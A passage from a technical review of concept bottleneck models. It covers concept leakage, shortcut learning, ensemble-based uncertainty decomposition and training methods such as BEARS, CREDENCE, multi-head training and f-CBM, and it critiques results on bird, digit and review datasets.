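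Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison alone is too harsh, because a detector can miss new attributes simply because it answers "absent" most of the time. Averaging the two columns, much like balanced accuracy, mostly corrects for this. The independent and joint models with species-level labels average 46% and 44%, no better than guessing, while the concept embedding model averages 66%.

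The researchers conclude that the models infer the concepts from the species. This is probably part of the explanation, but a model that classified the bird as a Blue Jay and output that species' usual attributes would always predict the old crown and miss the new one, and would score 0% in both columns. The actual scores are well above that, so either the altered attribute has some direct influence or it causes the model to misclassify the bird as another species.

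Independently trained models detected somewhat more of the new attributes than jointly trained ones, but they also failed badly. Per-image labels raised the average of the two columns by only 3 to 7 points. Changing the labels alone therefore doesn't reproduce on birds the improvement that Furby and colleagues found with playing cards, perhaps because the per-image bird labels are noisy and the same attributes still occur together.

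The artificial style of the generated photographs could cause some of the drop from real to generated images. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species that a separate bird classifier recognised in every generated test image.

### Robots with known parts

*Measuring What Matters* avoids image editing by generating its images from a known list of parts. Its robots have nine body parts, each with two basic forms, and 7,680 possible combinations. Researchers choose how often each combination appears and which rule determines a robot's type. They could make two parts coincide in training but not in the test, or redraw a robot with only one part changed.

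The published experiments use this control to remove some foot shapes from the training data. The training robots had only six of the ten shapes, which are five pointed and five flat, and the concept list contained only those six. In the test, 40% of robots had a new foot shape, so the correct value for each of their foot-shape concepts was "absent". Even after the researchers corrected every concept, an ordinary concept bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When a single concept for pointed or flat feet replaced the six, the figures were 91% and 93%.

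Label accuracy can therefore drop on altered images even when the detectors use the right evidence. Here the concepts were correct, but none of the concepts on the list could describe the new feet. On photographs, it would be much harder to tell whether the list was incomplete or the detectors used the wrong evidence, because nobody knows the true rule or has a complete list of the relevant properties.

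## Measuring uncertainty concept by concept

One way to judge whether to trust a concept score for a particular image, such as "grey legs" for one bird, is to train several detectors independently and compare their scores. Accuracy over a whole test set doesn't show whether an individual score is reliable. The swap test already requires several models, so the comparison takes little extra work.

### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

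The entropy of a score p measures how undecided it is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at p = 0.5. Let p₁ to p_M be the scores that M detectors give one concept on one image, and let p̄ be their mean. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez apply a standard decomposition:

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

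epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to come from the image, for example from blurred legs, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the detectors have not learned and shows up as disagreement between them. If two detectors both score a concept at 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one scores it at 0 and the other at 1, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. The mean score is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

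These names can be misleading when a model leaks. In the two-species example, a detector lowered its black-wings score to 0.75 to mark species B. If five detectors all gave the bird that score, the aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.56 nats, even though the wings are clearly visible. If three gave it 0.75 and two gave it 0.95, the epistemic uncertainty would be only 0.04 nats. The decomposition is therefore good at finding concepts for which the detectors' scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but it can easily miss a hidden code that keeps the scores on one side.

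### The Groove-billed Ani's legs

The five detectors that agreed on the Groove-billed Ani's black plumage and small size disagreed sharply about two other concepts, grey legs and an "all-purpose" bill shape:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 | Detector 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs, score | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Grey legs, entropy | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
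| All-purpose bill, score | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| All-purpose bill, entropy | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

For grey legs, the mean score of 0.52 has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Subtracting the mean of the individual entropies, 0.22, leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 0.47. Four of the five detectors were nearly certain but split evenly between yes and no. A user with only detector 5 would see a score of 0.99 and have no reason to doubt it.

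Five detectors that split two against three with complete certainty would reach 0.67, so Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez exaggerate slightly when they call 0.47 almost maximal.

The bill shape has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.41, and the detectors split the same way as they did on the legs. Detectors 1 and 4 reject both concepts, 3 and 5 accept both, and 2 does neither. If each detector had used separate evidence for the legs and the bill, there would be no obvious reason for the two splits to match. Species-level labels encourage detectors to predict the attributes that usually go with a species, so disagreement about the species would produce matching splits. One photograph can't settle this, but it suggests that the detectors may disagree about the species rather than the legs.

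### Attributing label uncertainty by freezing a concept

A concept can be very uncertain without affecting the prediction, because the head may give it little weight. To measure its effect, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez first pass each detector's scores through a frozen head. This gives five probability distributions over the 200 species, and the same decomposition, applied to these distributions, gives the label's epistemic uncertainty. They then replace concept k with its mean p̄ for every detector, leave the other scores alone and repeat the calculation:

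Δₖ = epistemic label uncertainty − epistemic label uncertainty with concept k frozen

Suppose a head chooses between two species, and the detectors disagree only about grey legs. If the head's weight for grey legs is 6 and its boundary is at 0.5, the five scores in the table produce a label uncertainty of 0.39 nats. Freezing the concept gives the head the same input from every detector, so the uncertainty falls to zero and Δ is 0.39. With a weight of 1, the same disagreement produces a Δ of only 0.02.

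For the real bird, freezing the "grey legs" concept removed 0.18 nats of label uncertainty, one of the largest effects of any single concept in the run. The average label uncertainty over all test images was 0.305 nats. The head predicted a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species, and gave the correct species a probability of about 20% (a cross-entropy of 1.62).

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that the grey-legs score flipped the prediction to the wrong species. Freezing doesn't show this, because it replaces the scores with 0.52 and measures how much the resulting predictions differ from one another, not whether they are correct. A better test would be to intervene by setting grey legs to its true value. If that changed the prediction to Groove-billed Ani, the leg score would explain the error. The bill shape could also have contributed.

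Freezing one concept at a time can also understate the effect of concepts that vary together. Suppose the head in the two-species example has a second concept with the same five scores and the same weight of 6. The label uncertainty is then 0.56. Freezing either concept removes only 0.16 because the other still varies, while freezing both removes all 0.56. For the Ani, it would therefore make sense to freeze the legs and the bill together.

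### Results on the bird data

For the five jointly trained detectors, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report these averages over the CUB test images:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty per concept | 0.033 nats |
| Epistemic uncertainty of the label | 0.305 nats |
| Rank correlation of label uncertainty with a correct prediction | −0.46 |
| Rank correlation between concept and label uncertainty | 0.93 |
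| Accuracy of the averaged ensemble | 77.6% |

The Ani's legs are thus an extreme case, with about 14 times the average uncertainty. The label's uncertainty is much larger than a typical concept's because small disagreements about many concepts add up in the head. The label's maximum is also higher, since with five detectors epistemic uncertainty can reach ln 5, or 1.61, for a label with many classes but only 0.67 for a yes-or-no concept.

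The correlation of −0.46 means that predictions are wrong more often when the detectors disagree. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which photographs a person should check. But blurred photographs and unusual birds would make almost any set of classifiers disagree and make mistakes, including classifiers without concepts, so detectors that recognised the species and ignored the legs could produce the same correlation.

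The correlation of 0.93 is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model's design makes a high value likely. A frozen head gives the same prediction for the same scores, so the label predictions can differ only if the concept scores do. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez infer that the concepts with uncertain scores cause the uncertain predictions. But the correlation is between two per-image averages, so it can't identify which concepts are responsible; doing so requires freezing concept scores.

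A more direct test would check whether a concept's uncertainty predicts errors in that same concept, using labels for what each photograph shows. The altered bird photographs in *SUB* would suit this test. If the detectors all classified a Blue Jay's new yellow crown as blue, their low uncertainty would be misleading.

### When detectors agree on the wrong evidence

If all five detectors use the pond to score "grey legs", they will all give 1 to a red-legged bird beside water, so the epistemic uncertainty will be zero even though the answer is wrong. Low uncertainty means that the detectors agree, but it doesn't explain why. Here they would have learned the shortcut from the same photographs. Separate runs can also converge on the same hidden code when they share a pretrained network.

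In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) describe errors that an ensemble could easily share. They tested models on classes that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. When a jointly trained model misread a part, it was more likely than chance to report the value that had accompanied the other parts in training. In one case, it read the wing as the variant that usually went with the beak. Even with the correct rules for turning parts into classes, a joint model and a concept embedding model gave wrong answers 93–94% of the time. The misleading pattern was in the training data, so retraining with a new random seed would not remove it.

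The low average of 0.033 on the bird data is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, because the same five detectors probably rely on cues to the species.

High uncertainty might indicate conflicting shortcuts, but it can also come from a rare concept with few training examples, or from one weak detector among good ones.

### Training detectors to disagree

A more demanding approach is to search for detectors that solve the task equally well but map inputs to concepts differently. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for models whose head is a fixed set of rules supplied by people and whose detector has to learn the concepts from the class labels.

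In their driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. One detector can report every pedestrian as a red light, and another can report every red light as a pedestrian. With either detector, the car always stops when it should. Averaging the two gives pedestrian and red light a probability of one half each, while a green light, which both detectors recognise, keeps a probability near 1. The average still predicts the right action but shows which concepts the task leaves undetermined.

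BEARS trains the members of the ensemble one after another. Member t maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁, …, p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

Here p_t is the member's probability distribution over the concepts, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The KL divergence measures how far p_t is from the ensemble's average, so this term rewards a member for interpreting the concepts differently from earlier members. The entropy term rewards less certain scores. In the decomposition of uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty equals the mean KL divergence between the members and their average, so BEARS increases during training the same kind of disagreement that the Groove-billed Ani analysis only measures afterwards.

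Using an ensemble also avoids a limitation of single detectors that score concepts independently. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates it with two handwritten bits and a label for whether they differ. A detector can swap 0 and 1 without making a label error, so for the pair 1, 0, a model that accounts for this ambiguity should split its probability evenly between "1, 0" and "0, 1". Independent scores can only express the ambiguity by giving each bit a probability of 0.5, which puts half the total probability on "0, 0" and "1, 1", where the label is wrong. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) studies this limitation in general and describes BEARS as a way to combine several such detectors. Each member of an ensemble can predict one pair that is consistent with the label, and averaging their predictions preserves the correct label.

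Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. One task used sums of the digits 0 to 4, with training pairs that determined the meaning of 0 but not of the other digits. The driving task used real dashcam images. The table shows the calibration error of the concepts with DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with logical rules:

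| Method | Digits | Digits, unfamiliar pairs | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, as it should be. The ordinary ensemble barely improved on the single model. Its method for making members differ ignored the rules, which Marconato and colleagues think is why it did worse than BEARS. This comparison is relevant to the bird results because the bird detectors differ only in their random seeds, but it doesn't test those results directly, since the bird detectors had concept labels.

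BEARS makes models less confident in bad concepts but does not itself repair them. On the digit task, concept accuracy was about 43% for the single model and almost the same with BEARS in later experiments. But the uncertainty can help people decide which concepts to label. In an experiment on images of coloured shapes, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 labels chosen by BEARS's uncertainty. It levelled off at about 75% with labels chosen at random or by a single model's uncertainty.

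The cost of training grows in proportion to the number of members, although ensembles of five to ten were enough in these experiments.

### Later tests of BEARS

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the ensemble with a single model that starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in step by step. Each choice can depend on earlier ones, so the model can represent several consistent answers. On the same digit task, its best version had a calibration error of 4.6% and a concept accuracy of 71%, compared with 36.8% and 43% for BEARS. A version trained with a simpler entropy term had a calibration error of 37.9%, no better than BEARS. On driving, BEARS had a slightly lower error, 16.0% against 18.9%.

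In *Moose*, Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with formal rules about digits and pizzas. One pizza task gave only a general property of the pizza. For example, knowing that it was not vegetarian left three possible recipes. In one digit task, the rules linked two digits through a chain of relations and usually left little ambiguity.

| Task | Method | Concept accuracy | Calibration error |
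|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pizzas | single model | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Ambiguous pizzas | BEARS | 87.9% | 12.3% |
| Ambiguous pizzas | diffusion | 78.5% | 2.6% |
| Linked digits | single model | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Linked digits | BEARS | 89.2% | 5.6% |
| Linked digits | diffusion | 62.7% | 4.6% |

BEARS helped when several answers fitted the rules but did harm when the rules already identified the right one. This makes sense because its objective rewards disagreement even when only one answer fits. A developer would have to set γ₁ and γ₂ carefully, or first find out which concepts the data don't determine.

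The method would also need changes for concept bottleneck models. If each member had its own learned head and no concept labels, the diversity term could lead the members to swap concept names, which would make every concept look uncertain. Concept labels would prevent this but would not help with the pond, because the legs and the pond occur together in the training photographs, so members that detect either one would give the same predictions. Calculating the diversity term on unlabelled photographs where the legs and the pond occur separately might help.

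### Separating detector disagreement from human disagreement

The entropy formulas estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the same scores. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* that the two estimates should come from different parts of a model. Their system, CREDENCE, scores concepts in text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service.

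A frozen language model converts the text into numbers, and five small networks use these to score every concept. The variance of the five scores is the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on cases where human annotators disagreed or could not decide, estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. CREDENCE also reports the range from the lowest to the highest score, which for the Ani's grey legs would be 0.02 to 0.99. Because the label head is linear, the researchers can calculate exactly how high or low each class's total could be if every concept varied within its range.

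The main evidence comes from CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Just over half of the concept labels are "unknown". The table compares CREDENCE with an ensemble of five ordinary concept bottleneck models:

| Rank correlation | Ordinary ensemble | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty with wrong label predictions | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty with annotators' "unknown" labels | 0.356 | 0.785 |

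The correlation of 0.785 is high partly because CREDENCE trains on the kind of human judgment that the test measures. The correlation fell to 0.356 without the separate output, and an alternative loss that needs no disagreement labels reached 0.523. Epistemic uncertainty hardly changed in these experiments, so the two measures responded to different parts of the system.

Epistemic uncertainty depended more on how the five networks were built. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave all five the same capacity, its correlation with errors fell from 0.287 to 0.212. Using fifteen networks instead of five raised it only to 0.312.

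The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can help people decide what to do with an uncertain review. The review "Disappointing." had low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty. The model correctly classified it as negative, but the review doesn't mention the food or the service. Label accuracy was 85.7% on reviews of this type, but only 56.6% on reviews with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, such as one that praised the lobster and called the service terrible. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend human review for the first type and more training data for the second.

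Their intervention results are harder to interpret. Correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 points for those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. But they report correcting the top five concepts, and CEBaB has only four, so both methods should have corrected all of them. On a data set of movie reviews, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points, but that data set has no annotator disagreement labels, so the result can't show that human disagreement identifies the most useful corrections.

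CREDENCE shares other ensembles' weakness with shortcuts. Its five networks receive the same inputs from one frozen language model and learn from the same concept labels, so they can easily agree on the wrong evidence. Annotator disagreement could still help with one source of confusion in the CUB bird data, where hidden and visible legs get the same species-level label. CUB has only one annotator per image, so it records no disagreement, but the annotators' certainty ratings might be a rough substitute.

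## Training methods that make concepts more reliable

The label loss pushes class information into a jointly trained detector's scores, so an obvious remedy is to train the detector on concept labels alone. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give four reasons not to always do this: it can lower label accuracy, concept labels can be noisy, some concepts mean different things in different tasks, and correlated concepts can cause detector errors even without the label loss.

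### Training on concept labels alone

The usual evidence for the first reason is the four-point advantage that Koh and colleagues found for joint training on the birds. Other bird experiments did not find this advantage. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attaches several heads to one detector, and each larger head uses more concepts from a ranked list. The standard version identified 73.20% of the birds, and a version whose detector finished training before the heads started identified 73.75%.

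A better optimiser can improve results as much as the label loss did. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained detectors and heads independently and reached 74.3% on the bird dataset. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, raised this to 79.0%. Joint training might also benefit from it, so the result doesn't show that independent and joint training are equally good.

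All of this applies to species-level labels, which fully determine the species. With an incomplete concept set, the loss of accuracy can be very large, as on Shapes3D, but there joint training got its extra accuracy from information that the named concepts don't cover.

Noisy concept labels are a serious problem. When Park and colleagues flipped concept labels at random, species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Concept accuracy was still 85.4% in the 40% case. Correcting every concept raised that model's species accuracy to only 53.1%, because its head had also learned from the wrong labels.

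However, Park and colleagues used independent training in these experiments, so the results don't show that joint training is less affected by wrong concept labels. In joint training, correct class labels could offset some wrong concept labels, but they would train the detector to respond to whatever separates the classes, which may not be the legs. Sharpness-aware minimisation recovered 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 at 40%.

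The argument from task-dependent concepts is weaker. "Large" or "damaged" may well mean different things in different tasks, but annotators can label the meaning a task needs. Joint training would let the label loss determine a meaning that nobody has written down. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez offer no experiment on this point.

Correlated concepts are a problem for both independent and joint training. Detectors trained only on concept labels confused shapes that always appeared together, and adding a loss on the task label does not train them to tell the shapes apart. On the altered bird photographs, independent training did slightly better than joint training at detecting new attributes.

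Separate training also leaves some leakage. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained a linear detector on top of a fixed image network, and then a linear head. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the model can work like an ordinary linear classifier whatever its concepts are. With random strings of letters as concepts, it still reached over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images. They added a non-linear step inside the detector to make accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but this doesn't rule out leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues also found it with non-linear detectors.

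### Several heads on one detector

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez keep joint training but connect one detector to R heads with different starting weights. The objective, averaged over the training images, is

(1/R) Σᵣ L_Y(fᵣ(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

The detector receives the average of the heads' gradients. Suppose one head has a weight of +4 from black wings to species A and another has −4. If both are equally uncertain about an image, their gradients for the black-wings score cancel, so together they don't change it. Training therefore does little to reinforce a code that suits only one head.

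This works only if the heads stay different. For fixed concept scores, the usual classification loss of a linear head is convex, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could settle. Heads that receive the same scores will therefore end up making the same predictions, wherever they started. Their five gradients would then be identical, so averaging them would change nothing and the method would reduce to ordinary joint training.

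To prevent this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use concept dropout. In every batch, they set a random 20% of each head's concept scores to zero and multiply the remaining scores by 1.25 to compensate. With 112 concepts, each head loses a different set of about 22.

With concept dropout, the heads probably differ less than they seem to. Averaged over all possible masks, the loss is still convex and is the same for every head, so the heads share a common solution and differ only because they have seen different masks recently. Dropout also prevents any head from relying on a single concept that might be missing, and this effect may matter more. Training a single head with dropout would show which effect is responsible, but the experiments did not include this.

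### The reliability penalty

A second phase of training discourages the heads from relying on poorly detected concepts. Each concept k first gets a reliability score rₖ, which is its balanced accuracy on validation images. Its unreliability on image i is

ωᵢₖ = (1 − rₖ) + β Uᵢₖ

where Uᵢₖ is the epistemic uncertainty of the concept among several detectors. The sensitivity of head r to that concept is the size of the derivative of its label loss:

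Sᵢᵣₖ = |∂L_Y(fᵣ(ĉᵢ), yᵢ) / ∂ĉᵢₖ|

Here ĉᵢ is the list of concept scores for image i. Training then adds this penalty to the multi-head objective:

η · (1/N) Σᵢ (1/R) Σᵣ Σₖ ωᵢₖ Sᵢᵣₖ

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez set β to 1 and η to 0.1. For a concept with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 and an uncertainty of 0.033, the average on the birds, ω is about 0.12. If the detectors disagreed as much as they did about the Groove-billed Ani's legs, ω would be 0.56.

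The penalty has two limitations. First, with two classes and a linear head, the sensitivity is (1 − p)·|w|, where p is the probability of the correct class and w is the difference between the concept's weights for the two classes. If |w| is 10 and p is 0.999, the sensitivity is only 0.01, even if the head relies entirely on a bad concept. The penalty is therefore weakest for accurate, confident classifiers, which can also leak. Second, a hidden code doesn't lower a concept's balanced accuracy if it keeps the scores on the right side of the threshold.

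### Results on artificial scenes and birds

On the artificial scenes, every version had a matched accuracy of at least 99.6%. The table shows the other measures, in percent, with the standard deviation over the 20 swapped pairs:

| λ | Training | Swapped accuracy | Concept agreement | Oracle-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one head | 26.1 ± 24.2 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | five heads | 48.6 ± 22.5 | 62.3 | 48.2 |
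| 0.1 | five heads and penalty | 50.5 ± 22.8 | 62.3 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | one head | 20.5 ± 24.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |
| 0.01 | five heads | 27.1 ± 21.9 | 52.9 | 29.2 |
| 0.01 | five heads and penalty | 29.5 ± 21.4 | 52.9 | 31.4 |

At λ = 0.1, using several heads nearly doubled swapped accuracy, and the penalty added only 1.9 points. If the 20 pairs were independent, the gain of 22.5 points from the extra heads would be about three times its standard error. But the pairs come from only five models, so the evidence is weaker than that. At λ = 0.01, the gains of 6.6 and 9.0 points could easily be chance even if the pairs were independent.

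The concepts were also still bad, with 62.3% agreement, barely better than the 60% a detector would get by always answering "absent". Raising λ to 1 worked far better, even with a single head. The extra heads would be more useful where a high λ is undesirable, such as when the concept labels are noisy, but the experiments did not cover that case.

The bird models, all trained with λ = 1, left less to repair:

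| Training | Matched | Swapped | Mean swap drop | Oracle-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 70.7% | 70.2% | 0.49 points | 99.5% |
| Five heads | 71.4% | 70.5% | 0.84 points | 98.3% |
| Five heads and penalty | 69.2% | 68.6% | 0.64 points | 98.2% |

Matched accuracy is slightly higher with five heads because of one weak detector among the single-head models, which average 71.6% without it. The mean swap drop rose a little with five heads, so there is no sign here that the extra heads reduced co-adaptation.

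The penalty lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%, and all five models lost between 0.9 and 3.1 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that the penalty often hurts performance. One likely reason is that none of the 112 bird concepts was unreliable by their criteria, and most had similar balanced accuracies. The penalty therefore discouraged the heads' reliance on nearly all concepts about equally, instead of mainly on a few bad ones.

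### Why a shared shortcut survives

In the pond example, a "grey legs" score that responds to the water predicts the species equally well for all five heads, so they learn similar weights for it. Their gradients point in the same direction, so averaging them changes nothing. Dropout doesn't help either, because the score is just as useful whenever it isn't dropped.

A hidden code can survive in the same way, because the heads train alongside the detector and can all learn whatever code it develops. In Cunningham's autoencoder experiment, by contrast, the decoders were frozen. Dropout can even encourage the detector to repeat a code across concepts, since a head loses all three of the concepts that carry the same signal in only about 0.8% of batches.

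Adding more heads can't solve the pond problem, because a detector that uses the legs and one that uses the water give identical scores on the training images. For the same reason, no other loss that depends only on those scores and the images' labels can solve it.

### Yes-or-no concepts and side channels

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) gave the head yes-or-no concepts instead of soft scores. They trained the detector and head separately on the true concept labels. For a new image, the model draws 200 random sets of yes-or-no concepts according to the detector's probabilities and averages the head's predictions over them.

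Separate training is important here because random draws only partly hide the probabilities. In the two-species example, the detector would draw a "yes" for black wings 95% of the time for species A and 75% for species B. If the model trained jointly and averaged over many draws, the best head could use this difference to cut the label loss by about 0.12 nats, compared with up to 0.69 for a head that receives the score. The code would still lower the total loss for λ below about 1, compared with 5.9 when the head receives the score.

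Models with yes-or-no concepts can't make up for an incomplete concept set by leaking information, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables. The model learns these variables, 100 for the bird dataset, from the class labels. A small additional network can estimate them from the named concepts alone, so a user can switch off the extra information from the image.

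When the models had only some of the concepts, the side channel brought label accuracy up to that of a jointly trained model. With the channel switched off, accuracy was about the same as in a model without one. The drawback of the channel is that part of the decision depends on variables nobody can name. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions on the bird data were less effective only when the model had trained with one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites them for the claim that side channels sacrifice the benefit of interventions, but their results contradict it.

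### Dependencies between concepts

Ordinary detectors predict each concept separately. If an animal has either fur or scales and the detector is unsure which, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of the random draws contain both. Havasi and colleagues therefore predicted the concepts one after another, using the image and all the earlier answers. This is called an autoregressive model. The table shows their bird results, where the second column is the share of images with all 112 concepts right:

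| Model | All concepts right | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft scores, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft scores, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best joint model's accuracy, even though its concept detector was trained without the label loss. This is further evidence against the argument that joint training is needed for accuracy, although the yes-or-no models also had a more flexible head, with a hidden layer. Training on the bird dataset took about five times as long as for the soft models.

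Because the concept labels are set per species, a model can reach high concept accuracy by recognising the species. Getting all 112 concepts right means reproducing one species' row of the label table exactly, and the model did this about as often as it named the right species. Once it has predicted the beak and wings, it can infer the leg colour that usually occurs with them. This avoids leakage, but it makes the "grey legs" prediction depend even less on the legs.

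*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a faster way to model dependencies between concepts. The model learns typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, and estimates the probability of each one for an image. When a user corrects a concept, the model multiplies each latent class's probability by the probability of the corrected value in that class, rescales the results to sum to 1, and updates the other concepts to match.

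On the birds, this model reached 72.4% before any corrections and 96.9% after five, compared with 67.3% and 76.8% for an ordinary yes-or-no model. One of this model's latent classes contains uniformly black birds, including the Groove-billed Ani and the Shiny Cowbird. Correcting one concept can therefore help tell similar species apart, but it can also give an unusual bird the attributes of a typical one.

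### An information bottleneck for each concept

Almudévar and colleagues penalise unwanted information in the score directly. Their model adds random noise to each concept's logit, and a third loss term, weighted by γ, measures how far the logit's distribution is from one that depends only on the concept label. For yes-or-no concepts, this term reduces to the squared distance between the logit and a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent.

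When a concept is present, the ordinary concept loss is almost zero for logits of both 6 and 12. The new term penalises both for missing the target of 3, and penalises 12 much more heavily. The noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, also makes small differences between logits hard to use.

The researchers tested the new term with their incomplete concept sets. Each cell gives the share of uncertainty about omitted, label-related properties that the scores removed, followed by label accuracy:

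| Data set | No bottleneck term | Low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1%, 99.9% | 10.7%, 92.7% | 6.7%, 46.0% | 0.0%, 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1%, 100% | 2.5%, 100% | 0.2%, 32.2% | 0.0%, 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5%, 73.8% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 18.1%, 70.8% | 17.6%, 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8%, 77.6% | 3.4%, 78.3% | 2.8%, 77.4% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

On the two sets of artificial images, a high γ removed the extra information, and label accuracy fell to about the level that the concepts alone allow. With a low γ on Shapes3D, the scores contained little information about the omitted wall and floor colours, but label accuracy was still 100%, far above what accurate concepts allow. The scores must therefore have carried information about the label itself, which the measure did not detect.

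On CIFAR-10, a high γ removed very little leakage, and the researchers think this may depend on the network's capacity. Concept accuracy on the bird data fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. The main practical difficulty is choosing γ, because the omitted properties are unknown in real use and nobody can measure leakage about them directly.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less leakage and higher label accuracy. Its loss limits how much the concept scores reveal about the image while preserving what they reveal about the label. This restriction is weaker because class information beyond the true concepts is also information about the label. The paper also measured leakage with impurity scores, which can miss this information.

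### A leakage loss and a more flexible head

The f-CBM of Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turns concepts-task leakage (CTL) into a training loss. For each concept, it penalises

[(I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)) / H(Y)]²

The nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information involves counting, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Moreau and colleagues instead place a small bell curve around each score and add the curves to get a smooth distribution. They then estimate mutual information by comparing how common a score is within its own class with how common it is overall. They square the difference between the scores' information about the label and the true concept's, which penalises scores with too little information as well as those with too much.

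They also replaced the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results. A higher concept score can then raise a class's score up to a point and have no effect beyond it. This suits their concept labels, which are continuous similarity values. With yes-or-no values, the curves would add nothing over a linear head, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The new head also couldn't compute a rule such as "a striped chest or a curved beak, but not both", because it still adds up a separate contribution from each concept.

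In a test on news articles with photographs, the new head reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. The leakage loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0%. The next table compares f-CBM with independent training on two sizes of the pretrained network CLIP:

| Data | Network | Independent: accuracy, CTL | f-CBM: accuracy, CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
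| AG News | small | 86.6%, 0.028 | 90.6%, 0.005 |
| N24News | large | 97.9%, 0.025 | 98.2%, 0.004 |
| 15 bird species | small | 66.2%, 0.032 | 79.3%, 0.026 |
| 15 bird species | large | 72.3%, 0.025 | 85.3%, 0.045 |

f-CBM was trained to minimise CTL, so its low CTL is partly expected, and the measure could still miss information spread over several scores. The intervention results are better evidence, because the model was not trained on them. On N24News, f-CBM was the only one of four methods whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers corrected more concepts. On the bird dataset with the large network, however, it leaked more than an independently trained model, and its concept error was more than three times as high.

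The loss would also be difficult to use with many classes, because estimating how common a score is within a species requires several images of that species. In a batch of 32 images from 200 equally common species, there would be on average only 0.16 other images of the same species for each image. Larger batches would help but would require more memory and more comparisons.

### Which results can be compared

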